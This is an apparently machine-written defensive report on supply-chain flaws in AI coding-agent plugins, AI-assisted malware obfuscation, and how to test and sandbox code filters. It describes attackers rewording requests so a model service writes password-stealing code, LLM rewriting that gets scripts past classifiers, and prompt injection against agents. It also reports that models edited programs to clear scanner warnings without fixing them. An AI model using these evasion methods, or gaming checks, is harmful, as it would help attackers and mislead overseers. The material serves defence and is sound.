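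*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, showed that four AI coding agents did not enforce this guarantee: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which commit it had received. A hash passed to Git is also a name that Git has to look up, and in three of the agents, a repository's owner could make that name lead to different code. Gemini CLI fetched plugins differently but was also vulnerable because it lacked the check. Even when an agent had received different code, it reported that it had installed the pinned version.

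The attacker has to control the plugin's repository. They could be a dishonest author, someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, or the new owner of an abandoned project. AIR says it earlier found 925 skills already in use whose repositories had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own figures, and it sells a marketplace that it says protected its customers from the flaw. Its description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is doubtful, because the earlier hijackings also attacked the route by which add-ons reach users.

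Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Whenever a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agent repeated the flawed procedure, so a swap could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without them clicking anything.

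Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line: after fetching the code, the agent works out which commit is actually in the folder and stops unless it matches the pin. AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June, but they responded very differently:

- **Anthropic** fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on June 16. Digital Matters found nothing about the fix in the release notes.
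- **OpenAI** fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its public changelog. AIR verified the fix on August 12.
- **Microsoft**, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub replied that its platform prevents anyone from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.
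- **Google** confirmed on August 4 that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. It advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

GitHub's reply is correct for repositories on GitHub, and AIR agrees that GitHub refuses such names. But Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, and some of those, including Bitbucket and privately run Git servers, allow these names. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users. The agent should do the check because it is the last program to handle the code before it runs.

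Google's advice has a drawback. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity has no plugin pinning, so attackers have no pin to bypass, but users also can't pin a plugin to the version they reviewed.

Digital Matters found no CVE number for Plugin4Shell and cites a report that none of the four vendors had published an advisory by September 18. Companies often search vulnerability databases to decide which updates are urgent, and such a search would have missed Plugin4Shell. A firm that uses these agents should check the agents' version numbers directly.

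### Keeping the reviewed version and the running version the same

The check that the coding agents lacked applies to any plugin. The installing program should compute the hash of the files on disk, compare it with the recorded hash, and refuse to continue if they differ, regardless of what the marketplace or server reports. This protects only what the hash covers. If a plugin downloads another program during installation, the hash covers the instruction to download but not the downloaded program, which can still change. A strict marketplace would require authors to include everything in the package or record a hash for each download.

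A hash doesn't show who wrote the code. To prove where a release came from, a publisher can sign it with a secret key, and the application can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing would stop an outsider from passing off a package as the calendar company's, but it would not stop the company itself, or a thief who had its key, from releasing malicious code. The public key should come from a source other than the package. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* warns that a compromised registry can serve tampered components with manifests that look signed.

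Straiker lists tampered program files and malicious automatic updates among the risks of MCP servers that run on the user's own machine. A firm can reduce both risks by pinning those programs and turning off their automatic updates. Controlling updates matters because an attack can move faster than a review. Pillar Security's *Hackerbot Claw* describes an attack that took less than 45 minutes. The attacker took over an open-source project through a mistake in its build automation and published a malicious version of its extension for the VS Code editor (CVE-2026-28353). The extension contained code meant to make the AI coding agents on a developer's machine collect and send out sensitive information.

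A firm that waits a week before accepting a plugin update gives other people time to discover a problem like this one. Some updates repair security flaws, so the firm needs an exception for urgent fixes that someone has read. The same delay should not apply to updates to the agent itself, because firms that delayed those in June would have kept the faulty check on pins.

Reviewing a new version takes less work than the first review because the reviewer can concentrate on what changed, which should include tool descriptions, documentation and dependencies as well as code. Comparing versions doesn't help if the first version was already malicious, so the first review deserves the most effort. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious in the first version OX Security observed, which must mean 82% of malicious components, not of all MCP servers.

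Reviewers can check a plugin's permissions more reliably than its author's description. AIR notes that plugins inherit all of the employee's access by default. Box's *AI Agents Are Creating New Supply Chain Crisis* recommends that skills and MCP servers declare the permissions they need, and that users grant them separately for each connection. These declarations only limit access if a sandbox enforces them. A calendar plugin plausibly needs to read and write the calendar, but its author should have to justify a request for the customer database. A person should review every update that requests a new permission.

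The firm can check less when a server is remote, because it can't hash a program it never receives. It can still store the tool descriptions it approved and compare them with what the server sends at each connection. If the calendar's publisher changes a description, the application should disable the tool and show the old and new wording side by side, with any hidden terminal characters made visible. Someone who looks after the firm's systems should then decide whether to allow the change, because a clerk with a customer on the phone will probably click "accept".

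## AI-written code made to pass detectors

A scanner could have caught Koi's 335 nearly identical skills by their shared template, but an attacker with a language model doesn't need a template. The model can write many versions of a malicious program that do the same thing with different text, or surround the harmful part with code that looks like ordinary office software. The published cases mostly concern phishing and malware, but they matter for plugins too, because many plugin scanners also work by analyzing text.

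### A phishing attachment disguised as a business chart

On August 18, 2025, Microsoft detected and blocked a small phishing campaign aimed mainly at US organisations. The attackers sent emails from a small business's hijacked account. Each email looked like a file-sharing notice and had an SVG file attached, with a name that suggested a six-page PDF. When someone opened the file, a script inside it sent the browser to a CAPTCHA page. Because Microsoft blocked the campaign, its analysts never saw the next page, which they think was very likely a fake sign-in form for collecting passwords.

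The attackers disguised the file in two ways. It began with the bars and month labels of a "Business Performance Dashboard", which were invisible on screen but would make anyone skimming the code take it for a chart. The attackers had also encoded the script's real instructions as a long list of words such as "revenue" and "shares", which the script turned back into working code as it ran. A filter searching the file for the phishing site's address would not find it. This is another case of the substitution gap, but here the attackers deliberately made the checked text differ from the running text.

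### Why Microsoft thought a model wrote it

The disguise was unusual enough that Microsoft's analysts suspected AI help. They gave the file to Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant for security work, and asked whether a model had written it. The assistant's answer was that this was highly likely, because the code was "not something a human would typically write from scratch". It gave five reasons:

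- The functions and variables had long descriptive names ending in random characters.
- The code was split into many tidy modules that repeated similar logic.
- The comments were wordy and generic, in formal business language.
- The disguise was thorough but formulaic.
- The file included formal declarations that the attack didn't need, as a textbook example might.

This is weak evidence of authorship. Microsoft's analysts already suspected that AI had written the code when they asked Security Copilot, and they report no test of how often it identifies AI-written code correctly. The features also have other explanations. Conventional obfuscation tools, which make code hard to read, can add random characters to names, and many human programmers write over-engineered code with pompous comments. Microsoft says the attackers "likely" used AI, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

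A model used to classify an attacker's file is also open to prompt injection. Google's threat researchers have found attackers using malware called FRUITSHELL, which contains prompts meant to get it past security tools based on language models.

### The signals that blocked the campaign

Microsoft's email protection did not need to know who had written the code. Microsoft lists five signals that it used:

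- **Sending pattern:** the sender and the visible recipient were the same address, with the real targets hidden in the blind-copy field.
- **File type and name:** attackers increasingly use SVG attachments, and people sharing documents don't usually name an SVG file as if it were a PDF.
- **Known infrastructure:** the script led to a domain that defenders had already linked to phishing.
- **Obfuscation:** the particular technique was new, but the fact that the file hid its workings was suspicious in itself.
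- **Network behaviour:** the phishing site tracked sessions and collected identifying details about each browser, which some phishing sites use to decide what to show to whom.

Only the obfuscation signal came from the script's text, and detecting it required no decoding. Microsoft sells the product that blocked the campaign, and we can't tell from one caught campaign how many similar ones the product missed. The case still supports Microsoft's main point that rewriting a payload doesn't change who sends it, how it arrives or where it leads.

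The boiler firm could use a much simpler rule. Customers have no reason to send images that contain scripts, so the mail system can reject such attachments, even if the words in them look harmless.

### Rewriting malicious scripts until a classifier passes them

*Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, describes an experiment measuring how well rewriting alone can disguise malicious JavaScript. The team's program repeatedly asked a language model for small changes to a script, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs. A second tool simulated the script's possible runs, and the program discarded any version whose behaviour had changed. From the remaining versions, it kept the one that Unit 42's own deep learning classifier rated least malicious and used it for the next round of changes.

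Unit 42 ran this on a few hundred malicious scripts, and the classifier's verdict changed from malicious to benign 88% of the time. In one example, the classifier's score for a script from a password-stealing page fell from nearly 100% to under 1% after three changes. Thirteen of the scanners on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten copy, even four days later. Unit 42 concludes that the method also works against scanners it wasn't tuned on. It reports significant drops in detections for its other samples, but gives the number of scanners for only this one.

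The 88% applies to a classifier that reads a script without running it. Because the program kept only versions with unchanged behaviour, a detector based on the simulation tool should have classified the original and the copy the same way. The researchers also knew the exact score after every change, which an outside attacker usually doesn't. A filter's owner can slow this kind of search by hiding scores from whoever submits the code.

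Attackers disguised scripts long before language models existed, usually with standard tools. One popular JavaScript obfuscator is downloaded more than 180,000 times a week. Such tools alter code in fixed ways that scanners can now recognise. Unit 42 took a random selection of scripts and compared the entropy (randomness) of versions produced by one such tool and by a language model. The model's versions were much closer in entropy to the original scripts, so a rule that looks for random-looking text would catch fewer of them.

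### Retraining on the rewritten scripts

Unit 42 then used the rewriting program to produce 10,000 new versions of real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, and added them to the classifier's training set. The retrained classifier's detection rate was 10% higher on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later. Splitting the scripts by date is sensible because a classifier in use has to classify scripts newer than its training examples.

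Unit 42 suggests that the extra training made the classifier less sensitive to surface changes. Consistent with this, the retrained classifier caught three scripts in November 2024 before they appeared on VirusTotal. They resembled older phishing scripts, with changes such as renamed variables and added comments. One was similar to a script from May 2022 but had a new function that sent stolen passwords out through the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 doesn't claim that AI wrote any of them.

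Unit 42 does not report the original detection rate or how many harmless scripts each version of the classifier flagged, so the 10% is hard to interpret. It also does not report running the rewriting program against the retrained classifier. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that retraining helps with ordinary variation in phishing scripts, but weak evidence about an attacker who starts the search again. Defenders who adopt the method should expect to repeat it.

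### A page that requests its script when opened

In January 2026, Unit 42 demonstrated a phishing page that arrives with plain-language descriptions of what its code should do, but no phishing code. When a victim opens the page, the browser sends these descriptions to a commercial model service and runs the JavaScript it returns. The researchers copied the functions of LogoKit, a real phishing kit that adapts a login form to the victim's email address and sends the password to the attacker. After they refined the descriptions, the model returned working code in most attempts.

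A scanner that checks the page in transit finds nothing malicious, and the script comes from a domain that many companies allow. Each visitor also receives a differently written script. Unit 42 researcher Shehroze Farooqi told Mayne (2026), in *Unit 42 Threat Bulletin*, that "there is nothing fixed to detect".

That is a slight exaggeration, because the page still has to contain the descriptions, a request to a server, and an instruction to run the code that comes back. A bank's login page has no obvious reason to run code it has just received from a chatbot service. But flagging requests to model services isn't enough, since an attacker could route them through another server.

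The model service's safeguards also gave only partial protection. The service refused a request that openly described stealing passwords, but supplied the same function when the request described ordinary web programming. Most web forms send their contents to a server, and this function was malicious only because of the page around it. The service therefore had the same problem as a filter that reads a program without knowing where it will run.

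This remains a demonstration. ITPro's *Hackers are using LLMs to generate malicious JavaScript in real time* describes a proof of concept, although its headline presents the technique as something attackers already do. TechRadar's *Hackers are using LLMs to build the next generation of phishing attacks* notes that Unit 42 did not say it had observed the attack in the wild. One part of the technique is already common, since 36% of the malicious pages that Unit 42 detects each day assemble or decode some of their code as they run.

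### What attackers have actually used

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) separates real use from experiments more carefully, labeling each of five malware families, including FRUITSHELL, either "observed in operations" or "experimental". The February and May 2026 editions add more cases.

| Case | What the model contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SVG attachment | Probably the disguise | Used against real targets |
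| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting documents, requested while the malware ran | Used against Ukraine |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Inactive code that served as camouflage | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
| COINBAIT | Probably much of a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange | Used by criminals |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts a further program | Probably a proof of concept |
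| Unit 42's rewritten scripts | Different text with the same behaviour | Laboratory test |
| Unit 42's phishing page | The page's script, written for each visit | Laboratory test |

PROMPTSTEAL, which Google attributes to the Russian state-backed group APT28, was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. HONESTCUE most resembles Unit 42's phishing page because it also requests code from a model and runs it immediately. PROMPTFLUX was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code to evade antivirus software, but in the main sample its author had disabled the function that installs the rewritten versions.

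Attackers therefore use models mostly to prepare code in advance. In *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026), Microsoft likewise reports that most malicious use of AI it observes is for producing text, code or media. Some malware obtains new code from a model on the victim's machine, but so far it is rare and often unfinished.

### Whether AI-made disguises give themselves away

Microsoft also claims that AI-made obfuscation often adds new traces, such as wordy names, redundant logic and unnatural encoding, that defenders can search for. Google's cases offer some support. CANFAIL's code contains comments identifying blocks that are never used. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to fill the file with harmless-looking activity. COINBAIT's log messages share a distinctive prefix and describe the theft as it happens, and Google calls them a unique fingerprint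 for the kit.

The attackers could have removed all of these, though, since comments and log messages don't affect what the malware does. By contrast, scripts rewritten by the model looked more natural in Unit 42's entropy measurements than scripts rewritten by the standard tool. The difference may come from the task, because a model that renames variables in an existing script has less room to add odd padding than one that invents a fake business dashboard. The examples are also a biased sample, because analysts can only describe the disguises they noticed.

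Signs of AI authorship don't show that code is harmful. The boiler firm's assistant draws bar charts in SVG, and its code may well have tidy modules and overly formal comments, in which case a filter that blocked SVG files for these features would block the charts too. Microsoft doesn't list any of Security Copilot's five reasons among the signals that stopped the campaign. Signs of AI authorship are more useful to investigators trying to link samples of COINBAIT.

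According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a later Google report found that automated attack tools currently favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces on networks. Google expects attacks to become stealthier as models improve.

### What defenders can still check

A signature is a stored description of known malicious code, such as a file's hash or a distinctive string. Hashes are the most fragile, because changing one character of the code changes its hash. A trained classifier is harder to evade because it generalises across similar texts, but Unit 42's experiment shows that enough small changes can defeat it too. Hashes remain useful for pinning plugins, where they only have to match the approved version.

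An attacker can rewrite a phishing page's code, but the page still has to ask for a password and send it somewhere. Unit 42 therefore recommends monitoring what pages do as they run in the user's browser, a protection its parent company sells, and opening suspicious pages in an automated browser beforehand. The automated browser may get stuck at a CAPTCHA, and a site that identifies its visitors can show it a harmless page while showing the user the phishing page.

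Checking which domains the code contacts works best when attackers reuse a known domain, as they did in the SVG campaign, and less well when they use a trusted one. COINBAIT, for example, loaded its images from the legitimate platform on which it was probably built. Google advises alerting on combinations, such as a newly registered site that sends data to a well-known database service. Unit 42 recommends restricting unapproved model services at work, but calls this an incomplete solution. The boiler firm could adopt that restriction with little disruption, because the only model service its clerks' browsers need to contact is the support tool's.

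In case a malicious message gets through, Microsoft advises customers to have links checked again when someone clicks them, remove delivered emails when new information arrives, and use sign-in methods that resist phishing.

The boiler firm has an advantage over a company that scans the whole web because it knows what its programs are for. Many legitimate websites build code as they run, so a web scanner that blocked them all would be useless. But a program that totals meter readings has no reason to decode a block of text and execute the result. The firm's filter can refuse any program that executes text as code without working out what the hidden text contains, just as a cautious filter for Chime refuses every `do`.

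## How filters are tested

The boiler firm might expect, from reading a few of the assistant's programs, that a rule against executing text as code would cause few problems, but it has to run the rule on many programs and count the mistakes to find out. Researchers and vendors have published such counts for many filters, and the same filter can look excellent or useless depending on what they counted.

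### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful programs that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are harmful. If D is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and b the share of harmful programs among all those the filter checks, then

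precision = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

Suppose a large service checks a million snippets of code a day and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. A filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100 malicious snippets. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is just under 1%. At one minute per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 21 people working eight hours each.

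Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch five more malicious programs but leave precision at about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to 49%. The false-positive rate therefore matters most if people review the alerts. If the filter blocks code without review, the service refuses 9,999 legitimate programs a day, and nobody looks for the five malicious ones that got through.

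The boiler firm's assistant might run 200 programs a day. At the same rates, the firm would get two false alarms a day and one malicious program about every fifty days.

As with the skill scanners, precision depends on the share of harmful programs in the test, so a reader has to compare the two. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested Bandit and Semgrep, two widely used scanners that look for insecure patterns in source code. On one benchmark, 80% and 83% of the programs that the scanners flagged from two Qwen models were insecure. But 81% and 87% of all the models' working programs were insecure, so flagging programs at random would have given about the same precision. The scanners flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs.

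### What CodeShield's published accuracy covers

The simplest test runs a filter on a fixed collection of labelled programs. It is fast and repeatable, so it is good for comparing two versions of a filter. But people can disagree about the labels. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years' experience, to label the same 50 programs as secure or insecure, and the engineers agreed on only 33. A difference of a few points between two filters' scores may therefore depend on who labelled the programs.

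Meta's CodeShield filters code written by language models, using rules that look for more than 50 types of weakness in seven programming languages. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports 96% precision and 79% recall for it, citing *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the third edition of Meta's security benchmark. The researchers labelled 50 model-written completions per language by hand. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* states that this July 2024 test concentrated on obviously insecure practices and left out subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic.

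Fifty programs per language is also a small sample. If 25 of them were insecure and the filter caught 20, the measured detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 59% and 93%.

In an outside test, *Poison with Style* (2026) ran CodeShield on vulnerable code from models that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. CodeShield caught 75% of the flaws that let an attacker run shell commands, but none of those involving missing input checks, file paths that lead outside the intended folder, or cross-site scripting. For an application that displays model output in a browser, cross-site scripting would matter most, so an overall recall of 79% would mislead its owner.

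Some products use a language model as the filter. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several such "guardrail" models on requests for insecure code. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 30.5% of the harmful requests and 4.9% of the harmless ones. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished the two, flagging 45.8% of the harmful requests and 45.5% of the harmless ones. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 31.3% of the harmful requests when given only the request and 71.1% when also given the response, but its false-positive rate rose from 27.5% to 60%.

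### What seven examples can show

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that limits which tools an AI agent can use. It can optionally check the text of the agent's answers with Llama Guard 3. In a test on seven saved answers, the filter flagged all four dangerous ones and none of the three harmless ones, which the paper reports as a 100% detection rate and a 0% false-positive rate.

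The exact 95% interval for the filter's detection rate runs from 39.8% to 100%. A filter with a true detection rate of 39.8% would still catch four out of four with probability 0.398⁴, or about 2.5%, and the interval conventionally excludes only rates that would make the result rarer than that. Likewise, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0% to 70.8%, because a filter that wrongly flags 70.8% of harmless answers would still pass three out of three with probability 0.292³, also about 2.5%.

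If a filter gets all n examples right, the lower bound on its success rate is the nth root of 0.025. A team needs 72 catches without a miss to put that lower bound at 95%. It needs 368 harmless programs without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, and about 37,000 to show that it is below 0.01%, the rate that made the alerts manageable in the million-snippet example.

The calculation also assumes that the test examples are a random sample of what the filter will encounter. All four dangerous answers came from one small model. When Sidik and Rokach connected their system to another agent, Llama Guard 3 classified the agent's ordinary tool calls as violent crime because of their format. They had to exempt such calls from the check.

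A test set built around what a filter checks also reveals little about how the filter handles other attacks. In one 20-task test, all eight attacks on AgentWarden failed. Sidik and Rokach then ran 949 attack cases on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and the attacks succeeded in 88.9% with AgentWarden and 90.3% without it. They explain that AgentDojo's attacks hide instructions in the text that tools return, whereas AgentWarden controls tool calls.

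### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

To find out whether a filter only recognises the programs in a fixed collection, testers can change a program's text without changing its behaviour and compare the filter's verdicts on the two versions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) requires that, for every possible input, the new program return the same value or raise the same error, have the same outside effects, and stop only if the original stops.

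Because of Rice's theorem, no procedure can confirm for every pair of programs that the rewritten version behaves like the original. In practice, researchers run the project's tests on both versions and accept the change if the results match. For a harmful program, the tests have to confirm that the rewritten version still causes the harm. Otherwise, if the rewriting broke the program and the filter correctly passed it, the tester may wrongly record a miss.

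Unit 42 rewrote only malicious scripts, but a test of scanners for agent skills shows that harmless programs need rewriting too. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports four kinds of rewriting that keep a skill's harmful behaviour. Some scanners no longer recognised the skill after its code had changed. SkillSpector, one of the scanners in the ClawHub comparison, still caught 100% of the attacks and would have ranked first on detection alone, but it also flagged between 80% and 93% of the harmless skills.

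### Comparing the filter's parser with the interpreter's

Differential testing looks for parser differentials by giving the same input to the filter and the interpreter and comparing the results. Fuzzing generates inputs automatically, usually in large numbers. *PickleFuzzer* combines the two methods.

Python's standard distribution has three implementations of the pickle format. Two load files, and the third, which the known public scanners rely on, only lists a file's instructions. PickleFuzzer generates random valid files, gives them to all three, and records any file on which one raises an error and another doesn't. For the two that load files, it also compares the data left in memory. During testing, dummies replaced everything a file could import, so the test files couldn't do any damage.

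In a week, PickleFuzzer produced more than 42 million files that caused such error disagreements. These files exposed 13 distinct problems, including one found by comparing memory, and all 13 appeared in the first six minutes. A shorter run with larger inputs found one more. Four of the 14 could get a malicious file past a scanner, in each case because the scanner's parser stopped with an error on a file that a loader would accept. A scanner that refused every file it couldn't parse would have blocked all four, but it would also have refused some valid files. The researchers reported everything to Python's maintainers, who had released six fixes by the time of the paper.

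A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the source code also found 14 discrepancies. Ten were the same as the fuzzer's, so each method missed four that the other found. One of the four the fuzzer missed could also be used against scanners. The fuzzer generates only well-formed files of limited size, so it can't find disagreements about malformed text, like those that caused trouble between web servers and firewalls.

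Sorting the results takes most of the human effort. According to *SmartOracle* (2026), most findings in a typical differential fuzzing run are not real bugs, and the effort of checking them is the main obstacle to larger runs. Testers can save time by starting with inputs that the filter allows but parses differently from the interpreter, since a parsing difference on a blocked input lets nothing through. They should also include inputs that make the filter crash or time out, because these bypass the filter if the application runs the code anyway.

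### Testers who adapt to the filter

A fixed test collection doesn't reproduce an attacker who rewords a refused program and tries again. In CyberSecEval 3, Wan and colleagues tested whether models would write code to abuse an attached interpreter, using single prompts with no retries. With Llama Guard 3 in front of the models, the compliance rate fell to 0%. They still expected real attackers to find prompts that got past it, and recommended monitoring and a secure sandbox.

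If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each version of an attack, independent of the others, an attacker who tries ten versions will get at least one through about 40% of the time. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal.

Adaptation can also happen without an attacker. Many applications send the filter's warnings back to the model and ask for a corrected program. In experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, models revised their code after receiving a scanner's warnings. On a benchmark designed to trigger the scanners, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with unguided models, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. The models learned nothing between revisions, yet the revisions tended to clear the scanner's warnings more often than they removed the problem.

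Some revisions also broke the program. One scanner rule flags a network setting that a benchmark of web applications requires, because the tests can't reach the application without it. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. Fewer attacks then succeeded, partly because the applications no longer worked. A test of any filter that sends feedback to a model therefore has to check that the final program still works.

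The report of an adaptive test should include how much time the tester had, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the filter. A failure to bypass the filter is weak evidence that it works if the tester had only one afternoon and couldn't see the rules.

### Running the programs that scanners pass

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) asked how many programs that pass static scanners prove exploitable when run, an outcome they call Static-Pass Dynamic-Fail. Their 1,355 Python samples came from three existing collections: SecurityEval, a set of security-related programming tasks; RedCode, a set of risky scenarios for coding agents; and CyberNative, a set of vulnerable programs written by language models.

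The study had three stages. First, Bandit and Semgrep scanned every file. The researchers removed the 701 files that either tool flagged, which left 654. Next, an agent based on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, looked for weaknesses in the remaining files and compared each suspected weakness with the official definition in a public catalogue. The agent examined each file five times, and the researchers kept only the suspected weaknesses that appeared in at least three runs. This left 394 in 235 files.

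In the last stage, a second agent based on the same model wrote tests to exploit each suspected weakness and ran them in a container without network access. After five attempts at each, the researchers classed 120 weaknesses as confirmed, 20 as partly confirmed, 208 as not triggered and 46 as inconclusive. The confirmed weaknesses were in 83 of the 654 clean files (12.69%). Including the partly confirmed ones raises this to 95 files (14.53%).

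| Collection | Samples | Suspected weaknesses in clean files | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityEval | 121 | 37 | 2 | 5.4% |
| RedCode | 810 | 315 | 106 | 33.7% |
| CyberNative | 424 | 42 | 12 | 28.6% |
| All | 1,355 | 394 | 120 | 30.5% |

The last column gives shares of suspected weaknesses, not of clean files. RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code, supplied 88% of the confirmed cases, so the overall result mostly describes that collection. Pourleyli and colleagues warn against using the overall result to predict how often ordinary generated code will be exploitable.

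Some features of the study lower the figure. The second agent tested only what the first had suspected, so the other 419 clean files may contain weaknesses that nobody tried to exploit. The container had no network or outside services, which ruled out some attacks. The figure could also be too high, because a single small model both proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, and no human analyst checked the verdicts. The model confirmed all 29 suspected cases in two categories of weak random numbers, but Pourleyli and colleagues point out that both agents may have recognised the same telltale function.

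The confirmed weaknesses also differ in how much they matter. Those 29 cases and 27 in which a program could use up memory or processing time make up nearly half of the 120. A sandbox with a time limit would contain the 27, and poor random numbers don't matter for drawing a bar chart. The first agent also suspected code injection in some files, but the second confirmed none of them.

The study tests how well scanners find mistakes in code, but a filter in front of an interpreter has to stop malicious code, which might contain no mistakes. For example, a program could read the firm's customer list and send it out without any programming error. The study's samples were vulnerable, but nobody had disguised them to get past Bandit or Semgrep. The study is good evidence that a clean scan doesn't make a program safe to run, but it doesn't measure how often these scanners would stop an attacker.

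Running the code also took much longer than scanning it. Scanning all 1,355 samples took 77 seconds, whereas the two agents took almost 29 hours and used 96 million tokens. A team could accept this for a test set or for code it intends to keep, but hardly for every program an assistant writes while someone waits.

### Testing the whole assistant

A filter that works well on its own may be less effective in an assistant, because the model decides what text reaches the filter. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) attacked two complete agents that write and run code. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the syntax tree for forbidden constructs, runs the code in a sandbox and cleans the output. OpenInterpreter runs the code without such filters and relies on the model to refuse.

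The researchers made 57,000 runs across six models, covering 25 risky scenarios. Some attacks put harmful instructions in the user's request. Others changed a tool's output, invented an earlier conversation, or planted a hidden rule in the agent's standing instructions. The researchers judged success by what had changed in the container, for example by comparing files with saved copies and listing the running programs. This matters because an agent can reply "Sorry, I cannot do that" and still run the code.

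The same harmful task succeeded at different rates depending on how it was worded. Step-by-step descriptions of a program succeeded in 62.5% of runs, plain requests in 55.6%, and finished code in 48.4%. When the attack was in the user's request, OpenCodeInterpreter refused about 37.5% of the finished code but only 14.6% of the descriptions. Ba and colleagues suggest that a model given finished code tends to copy it, and the syntax check recognises the copy, while a model given a description writes its own version, which the list of forbidden constructs may not cover. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, testing a filter on known bad snippets can make it look stronger than it is in use.

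To compare the agents fairly, the researchers also ran both on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Plain requests succeeded in 63.2% of runs on the unfiltered agent and 60.0% on the filtered one. Attacks using invented conversations succeeded much less often on the filtered agent (66.9% versus 87.1%), but those using altered tool output succeeded slightly more often (72.4% versus 69.6%). The altered-output tests were not equivalent, though, because on the filtered agent the researchers replaced the model's program with harmful code, which gave the model no chance to refuse.

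The comparison can't show how much the syntax check contributed, because the filtered agent also had a sandbox and output cleaning. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-5-mini, so the success rates are weak evidence about assistants built on current models. Scoring by effects is still useful for any agent.

### A test protocol for a team's own filter

The boiler firm, or any team that runs model-written code, could test its filter with the following steps. The tests should run in an isolated environment with no real data, and should replace anything harmful with a stand-in, such as a planted file containing a marker or a test server that the team owns.

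1. Write the policy as effects that a tester can observe, such as "no program reads a file outside its own folder". Decide in advance what detection and false-positive rates would be acceptable, and record the versions of the filter, its settings and the interpreter.
2. Run the filter on real programs without letting it block anything, and have someone read every program it flags. At 200 programs a day, two days without a false alarm are enough to put the false-positive rate below 1%. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 19 days. Someone should also read a random sample of the programs that the filter passes.
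3. For each forbidden effect, collect programs that cause it in clearly different ways. Write some by hand, and get others by asking the model in ordinary language. Run each one to confirm the effect. Count twenty copies of one idea as one case, and keep some of the ideas from the people who write the rules.
4. Rewrite both the harmful and the harmless programs, run them again to confirm that their behaviour is unchanged, and record every verdict that changes.
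5. Give the filter's parser and the interpreter the same inputs, including real programs, generated ones and malformed text. Treat a disagreement as a bug even if nobody knows how to exploit it. Check that the application refuses to run the code when the filter crashes or times out.
6. Give someone who did not build the filter the rules, the refusals and several days to cause a forbidden effect. Record each attempt. Fix the cause of each success instead of adding that one program to a denylist, then repeat the exercise with a different tester.
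7. Test the complete path, from the customer's email to the running program. Repeat each case several times, because the model's output varies, and judge it by what changed in the environment. Run ordinary tasks as well and count how many the assistant still completes.
8. Report counts and exact intervals for each forbidden effect separately. A result of 40 catches out of 40, for example, puts the lower bound at 91%. Keep every failure as a permanent test case, and repeat the tests whenever the filter, the interpreter, the permitted libraries or the model changes.

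If the tester in step 6 causes an effect even once, the team should assume an attacker can find another way to cause it. The environment in which the program runs then has to limit that effect.

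## Isolating the code while it runs

A sandbox has to limit what a program does even if its text passed every filter. No sandbox completely isolates a program from the host, because they always share something, such as a browser, an operating system or at least a processor. To escape, code needs a flaw in the shared part or in the channel the sandbox uses to exchange data with the host. Sandboxes therefore differ mainly in how much they share with the host and in what an attacker gains from a flaw.

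### What the code shares with the host

The smolagents executor shares a Python runtime with its host, and programs escaped by following references from permitted objects to forbidden ones. Compiling an interpreter to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers and some servers can run, removes those references. A WebAssembly module works in its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that the application gives it. If the module contains a complete JavaScript interpreter, the untrusted program's objects are bytes in that block, and none of them refers to an object outside it.

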